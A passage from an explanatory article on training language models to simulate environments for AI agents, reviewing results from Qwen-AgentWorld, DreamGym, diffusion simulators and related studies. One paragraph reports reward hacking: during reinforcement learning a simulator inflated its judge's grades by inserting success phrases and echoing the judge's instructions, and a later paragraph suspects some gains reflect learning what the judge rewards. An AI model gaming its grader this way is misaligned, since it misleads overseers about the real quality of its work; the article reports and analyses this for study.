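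The first stage continues ordinary next-token training on the interactions, together with specialist text on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. When computing the loss, the developers leave out most turns in which a tool merely repeats its input. For example, they include the full contents of a file that an agent opens, but only 5% of the tokens when a tool echoes a note back. This gives more weight to new information, which isn't always what a planner needs.

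The second stage uses 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason about what will happen before it writes the observation. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which another language model compares each prediction with the real observation and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. These grades make up 90% of the reward, and programs that check for correct answers supply the rest.

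During the third stage, the simulator learned to get higher grades from its judge without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Next-token training doesn't create this incentive, because assigning probability to a sentence that the real environment never prints increases the loss. The developers responded with the programmed checks, a rule that fixed content must match exactly, and strict separation of the predicted observation from the model's reasoning.

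They tested the result on AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions based on real interactions. GPT-5.2 graded each prediction against the real observation, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average score | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 47.7 | 26.0 |
| The same model after world-model training | 56.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 54.7 | 30.8 |
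| The same model after world-model training | 58.7 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 37.3 |

The training helped the smaller model more, and the larger one finished only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. Web search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best score of 37.8. As in the online shop, a simulator can't derive search results from rules.

In another experiment, the developers gave a model with no prior world-model training only the third stage, on terminal data alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and it also improved on software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and tool calls (53.5 to 58.5). They attribute the gains in the other domains to general knowledge of how environments respond. That may be part of it, but those gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal logs contain little information about search results. Some of the improvement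 probably came from learning the style of environment output, or from learning what the judge rewards.

### Practising inside the simulation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents entirely inside a simulator called DreamGym. At each step, a fine-tuned language model reads the task, the history and similar past interactions. It reasons about the agent's action, then outputs the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

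DreamGym also invents new tasks, and it bases them on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. This matters because of how the training works. A common method called GRPO has the agent attempt a task several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of eight attempts succeed, the successes get a score of $+1$ and the failures $-1$, and training makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing.

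These are the success rates for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Real steps by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 (recorded) | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

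The zero leaves out the real interactions that went into training DreamGym itself. Across all of the paper's agents and training methods, DreamGym alone did slightly worse than real practice in 10 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by up to nine points. Adding a little real practice beat 16 times as much real practice from scratch in 15 of 18 comparisons. (The paper's text puts DreamGym's success rates on WebArena above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%.)

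Other projects support the same conclusion. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) reports that training only in simulated environments raised an agent's success rate on Android tasks from 0% to 9%. *GenEnv* (2025) uses its simulator mainly to generate tasks matched in difficulty to the agent's current level.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) replaces the ordinary language model, which writes an observation from left to right, with a masked diffusion model. This model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order, so it can use words that come later in the text. If a developer wants a drawer to be empty, the model can keep the word "empty" fixed and write the rest of the observation around it.

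Deshpande fine-tuned both diffusion and ordinary simulators on 239,403 trajectories and used them to train three small agents in three environments absent from that data. Agents trained with an 8-billion-parameter diffusion simulator did better in all nine cases than those trained with an ordinary 27-billion-parameter one, by 5.3 points on average. The headline gain is much larger because it compares trained agents with untrained ones. In ALFWorld, one agent went from 5.7% to 53.6% with the diffusion simulator, but it also reached about 48% with the ordinary one.

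Long and colleagues' Trace2Env, the system that used a reference book and a record of changes, is an "agentic" world model. A language model acts as the environment and can look things up before it responds. It proposes an observation and a list of lasting changes, and a program checks the changes before accepting them. When an agent deletes a file, for example, the terminal prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail, so the simulator must record the deletion when it happens.

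Long and colleagues leave training agents inside Trace2Env to future work. Their results with plain prompting suggest that reinforcement learning in a worse simulator could reward commands like "put", which do nothing in the real game.

### One network that predicts and then acts

An agent can also benefit from learning to predict even if nobody uses it as a simulator. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an untrained agent propose several other actions at each step of expert demonstrations, carried these out in the real environment, and recorded the results. They trained the agent first to predict those results, then to imitate the experts.

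This method addresses the limited coverage of ordinary logs, because the network is trained on the results of actions an expert would avoid. On a travel site, for instance, it learns which error message appears after an invalid date. The method doesn't need rewards, but it does need access to the real environment.

Training a model to predict first worked better than imitation alone in all 24 combinations of eight environments and three models, with the same number of training steps. In WebShop, success rose from 41.8% to 60.2% for the smallest model and from 47.3% to 58.6% for the largest. Most gains in other environments were between 1 and 6 points. Using more alternative actions per step generally increased the gains. The advantage remained after later reinforcement learning in the three environments where the researchers tried it.

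The *Qwen-AgentWorld* developers skipped the imitation. They took an assistant-trained model with 35 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions of single observations. During this training it never called a tool or completed a task. They then tested it as an agent:

| Test | Before | After learning to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
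| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last two tests involve kinds of task that were absent from the prediction training. One possible explanation is that the agent's reasoning came to include more accurate predictions. In a task about setting up a mailing list, the mail server rejected an address as unknown. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery settings would be enough, and it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting those settings, and it fixed the right file. Across terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions in the agent's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

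This is strong evidence that the training helped, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the environment was the reason. The comparison model received no extra reinforcement learning, so practice at careful reasoning on another subject might have produced part of the same gain.

### Better predictions or more varied practice?

An agent may improve after training in a simulation because the simulation's predictions are accurate, or simply because it offers more useful practice. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) credits simulation with allowing larger and more diverse datasets. *EnvSimBench* (2026) objects that this project and a similar one never defined simulation accuracy as something to measure, which makes it hard to tell how much accuracy contributed to the improvement.

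An agent can learn more from a simulation than from the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used its simulator as a search engine for invented worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars. In the first 60 training steps, an agent that practised there improved from about 34 to 50.3 on WideSearch, which uses the real web. An agent that practised with a real search engine started at about the same score and reached 45.6. Since a real environment always responds correctly, the simulation's advantage must come from the practice it provides.

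The invented worlds worked partly because their search results were designed to leave out information, so the agent had to open pages to find complete answers. The number of pages it opened per task rose from about 2.5 to 4. With the real search engine, that number fell to 1.5 because the short summaries often contained enough information. The agent also couldn't answer from memory in the invented worlds, because all of the facts were new.

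But accuracy matters too. The same developers trained an agent on 4,000 simulated office and computer tasks, using two simulators. The agent's scores on two tests changed by $+1.3$ and $-0.1$ points when the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, and rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points when it was the specialized world model. The tasks were the same, so the difference must have come from the simulators' responses.

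The early-experience experiments offer another way to distinguish the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives without showing it what the alternatives led to. This raised success in WebShop by 5.8 points, compared with 11.3 when the network learned to predict the results. In ALFWorld the gains were 2.3 and 5.4. So learning the results of actions seems to help beyond the benefit of seeing a wider range of actions. But the preference training was unstable, which may have lowered its scores.

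Experiments that removed parts of DreamGym suggest that both explanations are right. The success rate in WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8% when the simulator no longer reasoned before predicting, and to 57.3% without the new tasks. In WebArena, either change lowered it from 13.3% to 7.3%.

Some comparisons change both things at once. Giving the Qwen simulator for tool-calling tasks extra instructions, such as when to return an error, raised an agent's score on one test from 24.6 to 33.8. The instructions made the practice harder and more varied, but they also gave the simulator more information about the hidden state. Similarly, Deshpande's diffusion simulator mentioned nonexistent objects in fewer turns (3.9%, compared with 8.7%) and left fewer groups of attempts with identical rewards (34.6%, compared with 47.3%).

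The most plausible reading is that a simulator has to be right about what actions do, but the facts it contains can be invented. The search agent could learn from results that gave a false population for Mars, but it couldn't have learned much from a search engine that ignored its queries. Value equivalence is based on the same idea, that errors do little harm if they don't change which action is best.

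### Does learning to act damage prediction?

Predicting and acting can also hinder each other. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared base models from 2023 and 2024, mainly Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The measure was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The feedback-trained models had higher perplexity on web pages, Wikipedia, new scientific papers and news. They were also worse at predicting recorded chats with assistants, the kind of text they were trained to produce.

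Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each type of text, and the feedback-trained models still predicted it less well. The lost ability wasn't easy to recover, though longer training might have restored it.

The feedback-trained models predicted their own text very well, giving their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the same question, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in about 60 of them. Many answers shared several long phrases in the same order, with different text in between. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and suggest they work as an outline.

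They propose that this reflects a real trade-off. An agent that starts a long answer must be able to rely on its own later choices. If a plan needs ten specific choices and the agent makes each with probability 0.7, it completes the plan 3% of the time. At 0.9, it does so 35% of the time. A predictor of human writing should instead stay uncertain wherever writers differ. They argue that a network with a fixed number of parameters can't do both as well as two separate networks could.

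However, the mathematics does not require an agent to be overconfident about its environment. In the lamp game, an agent can open the drawer with probability 1 and still give the lamp a probability of one half. To become a good agent, the network must stop imitating the average player, but it could still predict other players correctly if the text made clear whose turn it was. Whether real training preserves this ability is an empirical question.

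Some newer evidence fits the 2024 findings. G. and Lindsey found that assistant-trained models are more certain after their own text, and on AgentWorldBench a few newer models predict environments less well than their predecessors. Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters scored 42.9, while the Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 47.7. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. But the Claude decline depends on a 15-point drop in tool calls, and Opus 4.8 has the higher average across the other six domains. AgentWorldBench did not test whether more agent training caused any of these declines.

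Other results suggest that predicting and acting don't always conflict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, reinforcement learning that rewarded good predictions improved them, and the same network then became a better agent. The paper also cites Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who kept the next-token loss on the terminal's output while training an agent with rewards. This roughly doubled the agent's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Whether training a network to act makes it worse at predicting may therefore depend on whether developers also keep training it to predict.

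These newer experiments are compatible with Li and colleagues' results because they measure something different. Perplexity tests whether a model gives the right probabilities to text by many writers, while AgentWorldBench grades one predicted observation at a time. Suppose a drawer contains a lamp 60% of the time. A model that always predicts a lamp is right in 60% of cases, while a model that samples "lamp" or "no lamp" with the correct probabilities is right in only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. So rewarding single predictions can raise a simulator's grades while making its probabilities worse.

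A planner that weighs risks needs those probabilities. A more direct test of the trade-off would measure one network's next-token loss, on both ordinary documents and environment responses, before and after it learns to act. Repeating this with and without continued prediction training would show whether prediction gets worse because the network learns to act well or because it is no longer trained to predict.
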